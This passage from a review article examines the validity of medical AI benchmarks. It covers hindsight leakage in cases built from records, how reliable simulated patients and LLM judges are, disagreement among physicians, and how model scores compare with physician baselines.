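An emergency doctor would have asked the woman about her stools within minutes. MIMIC-IV doesn't contain the notes that emergency doctors write at the bedside, so the arrival information lacks the history of the present illness. The 14.2-point gap therefore reflects both facts that ordinary questioning would have brought out and facts that someone selected because the diagnosis was known. If questioning alone would have raised accuracy from 25.4% to 35%, for example, hindsight would account for less than five points. These data don't show how much each kind of fact contributes, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound.

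The arrival information also contains some hindsight, because the past illnesses and family history in it come from the discharge summary. This probably makes little difference, since the version that includes them was only 0.2 points better than the complaint alone.

The choice of models is a more important limitation. Because the terms for using MIMIC-IV protect patients' privacy, Zhu and colleagues ran everything on their own server, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT or Claude. The four models they used are small and date from 2024. Today's best models might do better with only the arrival information, which would narrow the gap, or they might be better at using clues in the summary, which would widen it. The gap showed no clear trend with size among the four models.

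In AI Hospital, the simulated patient reads the history, but the doctor agent doesn't. Hindsight would enter in a different form, because nearly everything the patient can tell the agent is something the original physician thought worth recording. The agent would therefore get fewer useless answers than a doctor in a real clinic. HindAudit didn't test this setup.

### Agents that order tests

Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents that could order up to eight examinations before diagnosing. The agents could choose from five laboratory panels, the first imaging report and the physical examination on admission, and they received the patients' real results. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on the same 1,053 cases.

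| Agent | Arrival information | Benchmark summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 44.6 | 48.7 |
| Phi-4 | 35.6 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0 | 41.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.9 | 38.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Mean | 30.7 | 37.9 | 43.2 |

The summary raised the mean score by 7.2 points and the discharge history raised it by 12.5. Only one of the 15 pairs of agents, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B, changed order, and their scores were close in every version. A benchmark built from records can therefore still show which of two models is better when they differ clearly in strength, even though its scores overstate how often either would be right at the bedside. It is unclear whether such a benchmark can separate models of similar strength.

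Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, took part in both experiments. With the arrival information, ordering tests raised their mean accuracy from 23.9% to 29.1%. With the benchmark summary, ordering tests did not help, and mean accuracy went from 38.6% to 36.5%. The prompts differed somewhat, and these small models may handle long exchanges badly. But the comparison suggests that if the text already points to the diagnosis, an agent that orders tests well has little chance to benefit from doing so, and its diagnosis score will not reflect that skill.

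Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from what the hospital documented on arrival, or at least publishing an arrival-time score next to the main one.

### Telling the simulator the diagnosis

The program that supplies test results often has access to the final diagnosis, so its invented results might give the answer away. To check this in HindAudit, Zhu and colleagues had five simulators produce laboratory results from a patient's history, with and without the diagnosis. A statistical program trained only on real results then guessed the diagnosis from the simulated ones. Its guesses improved by at most 1.4 points when the simulators had been given the diagnosis.

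Examination results generated by language models working from instructions alone were less informative than real ones. They kept 16% to 32% of the diagnostic signal in real results, while those from DiagGym's trained model kept 72%. With a stronger statistical program, these figures rose to between 43% and 62% for the instruction-only models and 76% for DiagGym's.

However, in 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually identify from blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure, a 32B agent had the right diagnosis in its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with simulated results than with the patient's own. The simulator had turned 61% of the results that were unexpectedly normal for the disease into typical abnormal ones, which may have given the agent the few values it needed. Zhu and colleagues chose this subset after the main test and treat the result as a hypothesis. The audit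 also covered only laboratory values, and a written scan report leaves much more room for hints about the diagnosis.

The researchers had written down the rules for five simulator tests in advance, and none of the tests found leakage. They found the effect of the case text afterwards, in exploratory work, where a chance pattern can easily look like a discovery. They therefore fixed a new rule that both gaps had to be at least 5 points in patients whose cases no language model had yet diagnosed. In these patients, the 1,091 in the first table, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The patients came from the same hospital database, so results could differ at another hospital.

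### Standards that clinicians write

KlinikeBench avoids several of the record's weaknesses because clinicians wrote its answer key. The key lists the questions a doctor must ask, even if the answer is no, and the tests a clinician considered necessary for that patient. In the chest pain case, such a key could include the question about flights and leave out the routine X-ray.

The cases that Fang and colleagues collected do not reduce hindsight, because each one starts from a disease and the diagnosis determined every symptom. In a medical record, hindsight only affects which real events were written down.

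A clinician's list also reflects the view of only one or a few people. The must-ask lists in KlinikeBench range from no topics to 26. Some of that variation must come from differences between the cases, but some may come from how demanding each list's writer was. Thirty clinicians rated conversations from the benchmark for realism, but their ratings don't show whether two of them would have written the same list.

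### Patterns from real consultations

MedConsultBench instead bases its standard on the habits of many doctors. Qiao and colleagues counted how often one type of question followed another in the 35,792 online consultations behind the benchmark. Suppose that after asking how long a cough has lasted, 40% of doctors ask about phlegm, 30% about fever and 5% about smoking. Under the benchmark, the doctor agent should ask about phlegm or fever next, provided clinicians have accepted those questions as sensible.

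This standard depends much less on any single doctor, so one physician's odd habits or local rules have little effect. It also includes questions whose answer was no, since these are part of the conversation even when nobody would have recorded them.

The main objection is that the questions doctors ask often are not necessarily good ones. If busy online doctors rarely ask about smoking, the benchmark will treat an agent that asks about it as less like a doctor. Clinicians can remove a bad question from the expected set during review, but a question's frequency determines whether it is a candidate. Qiao and colleagues warn that the consultations may contain biases related to patients' age or gender.

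The method also predicts the next question from the types of the previous ones and ignores what the patient said. If the patient with a cough reports bringing up blood, a good doctor immediately changes what they ask, but the expected questions stay the same. This may partly explain why even real doctors asked an expected question in only 58.5% of turns.

Online consultations are also short. They average 13.1 messages between doctor and patient, so a doctor sends six or seven, and some of those give advice instead of asking anything. A short interview satisfies most of the ordering rules automatically, because a doctor who asks neither of two questions can't ask them in the wrong order. A thorough agent that uses all 20 turns has many more chances to break a rule.

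### When physicians disagree

All three kinds of standard assume that another physician would have given roughly the same answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) collects evidence from several specialties that this is often untrue. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and only 48% on borderline cases with abnormal-looking cells. In trials of the American manual for psychiatric diagnosis, agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Radiologists disagree in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. A recorded diagnosis that depends on a biopsy, an interview or a scan has the same uncertainty, but a record that names a single diagnosis doesn't show it.

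Their own study concerns HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a stated criterion. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they split in 22.5% of them. A rough calculation shows what this means for a model's score. Suppose that every case has a right answer, that two physicians judge it, and that each gets it right with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

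q² + (1 − q)² = 0.775

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect model marked against one physician would then score about 87%. If physicians tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than they are right, and the true ceiling is lower.

Differences in how strict individuals were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreement, while cases where medicine has no clear answer produced no more disagreement than cases without any uncertainty. This is encouraging for benchmark builders, who can add missing context but can't settle medical controversies. The gain would be modest, because missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

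Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, over criteria on whether the chatbot should have sought more context. Symptom-collection scores measure something similar, so lists of must-ask questions may be among the less reliable parts of a staged benchmark.

Agreement also depends on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues gathered physicians' scores from seven published studies. Physicians agreed on 92% of diagnostic answers to difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on 88% of answers to real emergency cases. On a 19-point form that also rewards the quality of reasoning, they agreed on 67%. A longer scale leaves more room to disagree, but this result is also a reason not to read much into small differences in reasoning scores.

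*ClinConsensus* (2026) shows that the reliability of physicians' grades can depend on which model they are grading. Two groups of physicians graded the same 2,750 answers to Chinese clinical cases, with each group making 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. The study measured agreement with an F1 score that weights criteria met and criteria missed equally. The score fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the first group were residents, still in specialist training, and most of the second were fully qualified specialists, so seniority may explain some of the difference.

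### Cases the models may have read

Even a correct standard is useless if the model has already seen it, which is a risk for AI Hospital because all its records are public. GPT-4 scored only 58.9 on diagnosis with the complete file, so it probably hadn't memorised many of the records. The same score from a current model would be harder to interpret.

MedR-Bench uses only case reports published after July 2024, which protects a comparison of models from early 2025 against training-data contamination, but this protection weakens with each new generation of models.

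*DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark built from journal cases, tested for memorisation by comparing models' accuracy across publication years. A model that had memorised older cases should do worse on those published after its training. Most models showed no such drop. Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on cases from 2024, so earlier ones may have been in its training data. The test can miss memorisation, though, because a model trained on cases from all the years would do equally well on each.

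Testing on cases that appeared after a model's training ended is more reliable, because the model can't have memorised them. Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from 2025 onwards, giving it gradually longer pieces of the text. From about the first 40 words of a presentation that typically runs to about 1,080, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of the cases. It put it in the top three in 14% and in first place in 12%.

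Part of the explanation is the generous marking, since ten guesses can include many possible diagnoses. Buckley and colleagues graded the answers with a language model trained on physicians' marks, and one of the four successes they print is a borderline judgement. They suggest that such scoring rules may reward good guesses over reasoning. Whoever wrote the opening lines also knew the answer and chose which of the patient's features to put first.

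In a staged benchmark, a case that a model can solve from 40 words is a poor measure of how well the model questions patients and orders tests, because it can skip both steps and still get the diagnosis right. Benchmark builders can find such cases by asking for a diagnosis from the opening complaint alone.

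## How much the simulated patient and the automatic judge change the scores

The doctor agent's score depends on two other language models, one that plays the patient and one that judges the result. If the patient gives false answers or the judge marks generously, the score changes even though the answer key is correct and the doctor agent has done nothing differently.

### Does the patient keep to its file?

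Fan and colleagues checked AI Hospital's simulated patient and examiner by hand. Four doctor agents (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen-Max and Wenxin-4) held 50 consultations each, which produced 1,696 exchanges with the patient and 242 with the examiner. Two medical students judged whether each reply was relevant and agreed with the record, and a third settled disagreements.

Every patient reply was relevant, and between 98.1% and 99.7% agreed with the record, depending on the doctor agent. The examiner was right at least 98.2% of the time. That amounts to about 16 false replies from the patient and three mistakes by the examiner. In 4.4% of exchanges, though, the first two students disagreed about whether the reply agreed with the record, so the third must usually have decided that it did.

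The check covers whether the patient's statements were true, but a truthful patient can still say too little or too much. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) therefore also measured whether the patient answered completely, whether it volunteered more than the doctor asked for, and whether it revealed information in reply to a useless question. Over-answering matters most in a benchmark like AI Hospital, which gives the doctor agent credit for facts it never asked about.

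*MedRoundsQA* requires its simulated patient to answer "No" when the doctor agent asks about a symptom that isn't in the notes. This makes the patient's answers consistent, but the patient may deny a symptom that the real patient had and the notes left out. AI Hospital's rule for unrecorded tests has a similar problem.

*TeleMedBench* (2026) counts a simulated patient's reply as correct if it contains at least one statement that can be compared with the record and none that contradicts it. A reply with an invented detail can still pass if the record doesn't mention the subject. The benchmark also gives each patient an agenda, such as disclosing a fact, asking a question or correcting an earlier statement, and checks whether the patient carried it out, which is harder to pass by saying little.

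### Does the patient behave like a person?

Fang and colleagues asked 30 clinicians to rate 50 unlabelled conversations on five-point scales. In 35 of them a clinician talked to KlinikeBench's simulated patient, and the other 15 came from MTS-Dialog, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations. The simulated patient scored higher than the MTS-Dialog patients on disclosing its history gradually (3.69 against 3.43), showing appropriate emotion (3.50 against 3.31) and human-likeness (3.76 against 3.45).

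The reference conversations scored oddly low for human-likeness, at 3.45 on a scale where 5 means indistinguishable from a real patient. Fang and colleagues call them real conversations "adopted from real patient records", which leaves unclear how heavily they were rewritten. The clinicians may also have expected patients to be more orderly than they are. And despite the 4,500 ratings in all, the comparison depends on only 15 reference conversations, so a few stilted ones could explain the difference.

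A highly rated patient simulator may still have room to become more realistic. Four clinicians gave *PatientSim* (2025), a simulator with adjustable personality, language ability and memory, an average of 3.89 out of 4. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) compared it with a version that describes symptoms more vaguely. Over 41 scenarios, three physicians preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% and PatientSim in 24.4%, and found the two comparable in the rest. The physicians hardly agreed (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.48 in cases where they felt competent to judge and had a clear preference. A vaguer patient also makes the test harder, because the doctor agent has to use turns asking for clarification.

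Making a simulated patient more realistic can also make it less accurate. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), giving DeepSeek-V3 a psychological profile to act out made it depart from the medical record more often and reveal more irrelevant private information. Baichuan had an interest in this result because it presents its own simulator as the solution, but the problem is plausible for any model that has to play a role and recall a medical record at the same time.

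### Simulated users and real ones

A stricter test is whether simulated patients predict results with real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being in one of ten medical scenarios. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

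Some of that loss came from users who ignored good suggestions, which can't happen in a benchmark where the doctor agent gives the diagnosis. A fairer comparison is how often the model mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. The rate was 65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+, which is 18 to 32 points lower than with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One user seems to have held information back on purpose to test the model.

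Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the people. The simulated users got better and less varied results than the real ones, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human scores. The three models tested date from 2024 and were answering members of the public instead of conducting a medical interview. A doctor agent that asks good questions might recover much of what these users left out, but testing it on a simulated patient that always answers truthfully and remembers its whole file won't show whether it can.

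A later experiment is more encouraging about simulated patients. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained an agent on simulated patients, then tested it on psychiatrists acting as patients. Each psychiatrist played the same patient twice, once for the trained agent and once for the model it was built from. Ratings of the transcripts favoured the trained agent in 46 of 60 pairs (76.7%, 95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). The trained agent averaged about 3.05 out of 5, against 2.32 for the original model.

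Practice with simulated patients can therefore teach an agent skills that also work with people. But psychiatrists know which facts matter, and they followed rules about when to disclose them, so they are probably easier to interview than patients. The result also shows only that one agent is better than another. It is harder for a simulator to predict how often an agent will succeed with real patients, and simulators failed a version of that test in Bean and colleagues' study.

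### A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis

Many patients arrive with their own theory of what is wrong. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini play the patients in 1,273 exam questions from MedQA, each as both a standard and a biased patient. The standard patient described the case neutrally. The biased patient believed one of the wrong answers, emphasised the facts that supported it and never changed its mind, but still mentioned the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor agent chose one of four answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

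| Doctor agent | Standard patient | Biased patient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | −22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | −19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 | −39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | −25.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored 25%, the same as random guessing would, but 81% of its wrong answers were the patient's own theory. It therefore agreed with the patient's mistake in about 61% of all cases (0.75 × 0.81). The biased patient also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and that of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

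Instructing the models to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered between 2.5 and 5.5 points. Much of the remaining loss could be recovered from the same conversations. When Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5's transcripts with biased patients to o1-mini, a reasoning model, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. When o1-mini did the whole task itself, it lost only about two points with the biased patient, so current reasoning models may be much less vulnerable to this bias than the six in the table.

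Zuo and colleagues point out that their patient is an extreme case, since real patients often have milder or changing opinions. The simulated patient also gave the test findings at the start and used medical terms, so the experiment tested resistance to persuasion more than interviewing. Still, the lesson for benchmark builders is that the patient's personality affects how hard the test is. A score earned with a neutral, cooperative patient may not predict well how the agent would do with a stubborn one.

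### Swapping the patient model

Fang and colleagues tested whether the choice of model to play the patient affects the scores. On 50 KlinikeBench cases, they replaced the default patient, GPT-5.4-mini, with ten other models in turn and kept the same judge. The table gives the strict pass rate, the share of cases in which the agent met every requirement, for the five doctor agents that also appear in their separate experiment on step limits. That experiment seems to include a second run with the default patient.

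| Doctor agent | Default patient, first run | Default patient, second run | Range with the ten other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 30 | 28 | 26 to 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 34 | 27.7 to 38 |
| Grok-4.7 | 20 | 22 | 24 to 36 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 20 | 20 | 6 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 20 | 14 to 24 |
| Mean of the five | 20.4 | 24.8 | 23.2 to 27.2 |

Repeating the run with GPT-5.4-mini as the simulated patient moved the five agents' mean score by 4.4 points, more than the difference between the easiest and hardest of the ten replacements. The first run alone suggests that GPT-5.4-mini is an unusually difficult patient, because the mean was lower than with any replacement, but the second run's mean falls within the replacements' range.

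The top of the ranking changed between runs and between simulated patients. GPT-6-astra came first with the default patient in the first run, but Claude Opus 5 was ahead of it in the second. With the ten replacement patients, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok-4.7 each came first or tied for first at least three times. The bottom was much more stable. Of the eight doctor agents in the full experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Gemini models took the last three places with all ten replacement patients, once in a tie. So 50 cases are enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to identify the best agent.

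*MedRoundsQA* reports a smaller effect. As the doctor agent, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 30% of 100 cases when DeepSeek-Chat played the patient, 31% when GPT-4o did and 29% when Claude did. A strict pass rate should vary more than diagnostic accuracy, since one unclear answer from the patient can make the agent fail a requirement without changing its diagnosis. The experiment covers only one doctor agent, and with 100 cases it could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

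### How the judge marks a report

AI Hospital instructs GPT-4 to act as a senior medical expert and compare an intern's report with the expert's. For each of the five sections, GPT-4 writes a short analysis, ignoring style and grammar, and then picks one of the four grades. Under these instructions, a "largely consistent" diagnosis is "basically correct" and a "partially consistent" one "contains errors", but the boundary between these two grades is undefined, although they are 33.3 points apart in each case. GPT-4 grades all five sections in one reply, so an obviously wrong diagnosis might affect how it grades the symptoms.

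To check these grades, Fan and colleagues had physicians mark 50 reports from each system on the same scale. They state that the physicians' averages differed from GPT-4's by at most 4 points, but one of the 28 comparisons in their table exceeds that limit. For the reasons that GPT-4 gave for its diagnoses, the two averages are 27.33 and 22.67, a difference of 4.67 points. The excess equals a single grade step on one report, so it has little effect on their conclusion.

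The more serious problem is that 4 points is large compared with the differences between the models. In the same sample, Qwen-Max's reasons score 0.7 points higher than GPT-4's in one set of marks and 6 points higher in the other. The table doesn't label which set is the physicians'. In the main results, where GPT-4 judged all 506 cases, GPT-4's reasons score 2 points higher than Qwen-Max's.

### Close averages and disagreement on single cases

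Two markers can have the same average and disagree about most of the reports. Suppose that a physician and a judge each mark 50 diagnoses as right or wrong, and each calls 35 of them wrong. Their averages are identical. But if the judge had picked its 35 at random, the two would agree on only about 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the reports, and all of that agreement would be luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the luck:

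κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two agreed on 79% of the reports, κ would be (0.79 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.5. Fan and colleagues publish only averages, so readers can't calculate κ for their judge. They also don't report how closely two physicians would have agreed, which is the most agreement one could ask of a judge.

*DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that teach patients how to look after themselves after a hospital stay, reports how well physicians agreed with each other and with the judge. On conversation quality, agreement was 0.87 between physicians and 0.82 between the judge and physicians, on a measure that gives partial credit for close scores. The rank correlation was only 0.21 between physicians and 0.28 between the judge and physicians, so they rated the conversations about equally good but did not rank them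 consistently. On whether the model's statements about the patient's condition were safe and correct, κ was 0.59 between physicians and 0.41 between the judge and physicians, mainly because the judge reported harm too often.

Disagreement on single cases matters less if it is random, because random errors mostly cancel out over 506 cases. Errors that favour one model remain, however many cases there are.

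### Do judges favour their own reports?

Because GPT-4 judged its own reports in AI Hospital, Fan and colleagues repeated the marking with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek. They conclude that Qwen-Max tends to give its own reports higher scores. The table shows each doctor agent's average across the five section scores.

| Doctor agent | GPT-4 as judge | DeepSeek as judge | Qwen-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
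| GPT-3.5 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| Wenxin-4 | 35.3 | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 35.5 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4 | 39.4 | 36.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a team | 47.4 | 46.7 | 45.2 |

Qwen-Max scores higher than GPT-4 only when Qwen-Max is the judge. But Qwen-Max's average is no higher with itself as judge than with the others, and the biggest change is in GPT-4's average. GPT-4 leads Qwen-Max by 3.9 points when GPT-4 is the judge and by 1.1 points when the judge is DeepSeek, which was not being evaluated. The figures are at least as good evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own answers as that Qwen-Max did.

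The clearest sign of Qwen-Max's bias toward its own reports is in the symptom section, where it scored the other three single models 13 to 17 points lower than GPT-4 did, but its own reports only 6 points lower. The rest of its scores are hard to interpret because the rows for Wenxin-4 and Qwen-Max are identical to two decimal places in four of the five sections and differ by 0.22 in the fifth. Two models are unlikely to get the same four averages over 506 cases by chance, so this is probably a copying error, and there is no way to tell which row is right.

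The team of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is far ahead, by about ten points, whichever judge does the scoring. A lead of three points might disappear with a different judge.

### Changing the judge in KlinikeBench

The judge in KlinikeBench has less to decide, only whether the doctor agent explicitly asked about each must-ask topic. Fang and colleagues had four models judge the same finished conversations from eight doctor agents, so any change in the pass rate came from the judge alone.

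The ranking of the models was mostly stable, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-flash were last under every judge. GPT-6-astra came first with GPT-5.4-mini as judge and tied with Claude Opus 5.5 under GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.5. Under Gemini-3.5-flash, its pass rate fell from 30% to 20%, behind both Claude Opus models. That difference is five of the 50 cases, and in each one the result depended on whether the judge counted a question as having raised the topic. Gemini-3.5-flash was the strictest judge, with a mean pass rate of 15.3%, compared with 21.0% under GPT-5.4.

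Fang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini twice on the same conversations, at the setting that should make its answers most repeatable. The number of cases passed still changed by one or two for five of the eight agents.

### A language model as clinical examiner

MedQA-CS, the benchmark modelled on medical schools' clinical examinations, compares automatic judges with experts separately for each part of the consultation. Three experts marked GPT-4's answers, and Yao and colleagues then had several models mark the same answers using the same rules, which differ by section. A question to the patient earns a point if it matches one in the question bank and doesn't repeat an earlier one, while the list of physical examinations loses marks for unnecessary ones. The table shows how strongly each judge's marks correlated with the experts' average. All the judges are from 2023 or 2024.

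| Judge | Questions | Physical examination | Closing talk with the patient | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert against another | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

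GPT-4 was as good as a human expert at marking the doctor's questions but clearly worse at marking diagnoses and the closing talk, where the doctor explains the findings and answers worries. Yao and colleagues' experts agreed with one another quite well about the closing talk, although they thought it was more subjective. GPT-3.5's marks were useless in every section.

Yao and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, to imitate GPT-4's marking. Its marks had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' for both questions and physical examinations, but below 0.3 for diagnosis. A developer who validated this judge only on questions and examinations would not have found that it failed on diagnosis.

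The expert-marked set for the small judge contained ten cases. If the correlations in the table also rest on ten cases, they are very uncertain: GPT-4's 0.78 for diagnosis could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.95. Correlation also does not detect leniency. A judge that gave every answer 20 points too many would still have a correlation of 1, and only a comparison of averages like the one in AI Hospital would reveal the problem.

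### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark should therefore publish, for each stage, how well the judge agrees with physicians on single cases, how well physicians agree with each other, and how far the judge's average score is from the physicians' average. The sample should include reports from several doctor agents, because checking only one agent's reports can't show whether the judge favours some agents over others. Preferably, the judge should not be one of those agents.

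Repeated runs show how much of a score is luck, but they can't replace more cases. The variance of a pass rate is roughly

variance = B/n + W/(n × r)

where n is the number of cases, r is the number of runs per case, B measures how much the chance of passing differs between cases, and W measures the luck within a case. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing half of the cases and no chance of passing the others. Its true pass rate is 30%, B is 0.09 and W is 0.12. One run on 50 cases gives a standard error of 6.5 points. Five runs on the same cases reduce it to 4.8 points, while one run on 250 cases, which costs the same, reduces it to 2.9.

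Repeating the runs helps more when comparing two agents on the same cases, because the difficulty of the cases then affects both agents. If both agents have the chances in the example, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.9 points after one run on 50 cases and 3.1 points after five runs.

A confidence interval for such a difference is easy to calculate with a paired bootstrap. A program draws 50 cases at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two agents on that draw. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval doesn't include the effect of changing the patient model, so a benchmark should also run at least one other patient model and publish the scores from each.

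Fang and colleagues report such intervals for their experiments on step limits and training, but not for their main ranking of 31 models. In that ranking, GPT-6-astra passed 24.3% of cases, GPT-5.6-sol 23.7%, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 23.4% each. If results vary by chance as much as in the example above, the difference between any two of these scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points with one run on 333 cases. Gaps of at most 0.9 points are therefore too small to rank these four models.

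## How models compare with physicians on each stage

GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 for diagnosis in AI Hospital's consultations. That could mean that the model diagnosed poorly or that the test was very hard. The medical records can't show which, because the physician who wrote a record would get full marks by definition. To find out how hard the test is, other physicians would have to take it with the same simulated patients and the same ten turns, and they might score 80 or 35.

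### Agreement and competition

Many comparisons with physicians only measure agreement. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DxDirector*, asked specialists at a leading Chinese hospital to judge a model's diagnoses for 160 real cases from nine departments. They report that in many departments the model could have replaced the specialist in 60% to 75% of cases. The model did about as well as a colleague if a second specialist would have agreed with the first in 70% of these cases, but much worse if the two would have agreed in 95%.

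MedConsultBench's scores for real consultations and for models aren't directly comparable, even though Qiao and colleagues calculated both with the same formulas. The doctors in those consultations were talking to real patients, and their habits helped determine the answer key.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) compares models with physicians in two ways, using the records of 2,400 American emergency patients with one of four common causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis or an inflamed pancreas. In the first comparison, four hospital doctors and five models diagnosed 80 patients from their complete files. In the second, some of the models had to request the findings themselves, and Hager and colleagues measured how well their requests agreed with clinical guidelines and with what the patients' own doctors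 had ordered. Those doctors had ordered tests from every necessary category, while one model, OASST, requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with an inflamed pancreas. The four doctors in the first comparison never had to order a test, so the study has no physician score for questioning or test choice.

Physicians' scores indicate how hard the diagnoses were. On the abdominal cases, physicians averaged about 89%, and the models, all based on Llama 2 from 2023, scored 16 to 25 points lower. On SDBench, physicians diagnosed only about 20% of the cases correctly. Relative to physicians, GPT-4o's 49% on SDBench is therefore a better result than the 68% OASST scored with complete files on the abdominal cases.

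Comparing models with physicians can also reveal questionable test cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 cases. All five systems missed the expected diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case missed it too. Some of these cases may just be difficult, but the answer key could also be wrong, or the patient's file may lack a fact needed for the diagnosis.

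### The physicians who took the tests

Five contests provide most of the evidence.

| Study | Physicians | Task | Physician scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | Four hospital doctors: three German residents and a senior American | Diagnose 80 patients from complete files | Diagnosis |
| SDBench | 21 generalists from the US and UK | Question, order tests and diagnose | Diagnosis and cost |
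| ScanBench | Attending physicians from top-grade Chinese hospitals, with at least five years' experience | All three stages | All three stages |
| ClinDiag | Physicians working alone or with a model | Take a history, examine, order tests and diagnose | Errors at each step |
| Nkansah and colleagues | Five specialists and three residents in family or internal medicine in Poland | 30 typed consultations each | Test plan and diagnosis |

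Hager and colleagues, SDBench, and Nkansah and colleagues do not report a score for physicians' questioning. In SDBench and in Nkansah and colleagues' study, physicians asked the questions but were scored only on the outcome.

ScanBench's expert baseline comes from Baichuan itself, and the evaluation section of *Baichuan-M3* gives neither the number of doctors nor their specialties.

ClinDiag comes from *Grounding Large Language Model in Clinical Diagnostics*, which assembled 4,421 real cases from 32 specialties. The researchers trained a model, ClinDiag-GPT, on over 8,000 cases and compared it with physicians working alone and physicians using the model. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 consultations by the model and 180 by each group of physicians. The other models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

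### Questioning

In ScanBench, Baichuan-M3, which had been trained on similar checklists, scored more than 20 points higher than the physicians on questioning. GPT-5.2-High, a general-purpose model, also scored higher than the physicians on the whole checklist, but by a much smaller margin (62.5 against less than 55). On danger signs, the physicians scored 40.1, little more than half of Baichuan-M3's score, and the best of the other models, Qwen3-235B, scored 48.3.

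The checklists are biased towards thoroughness, which may explain part of the physicians' low score. A doctor who scores 55 has still covered about 16 of the 29 items in an average case. The low score for danger signs is harder to excuse. Either the physicians skipped important questions or the list includes warning signs that a sensible doctor wouldn't ask about in that case.

In ClinDiag, by contrast, ClinDiag-GPT made an error in history taking in 18.3% of its consultations, compared with 15.6% for physicians working alone. The physicians also scored slightly higher for the completeness of their histories (3.69 against 3.43, apparently out of 5). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

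### Choosing tests

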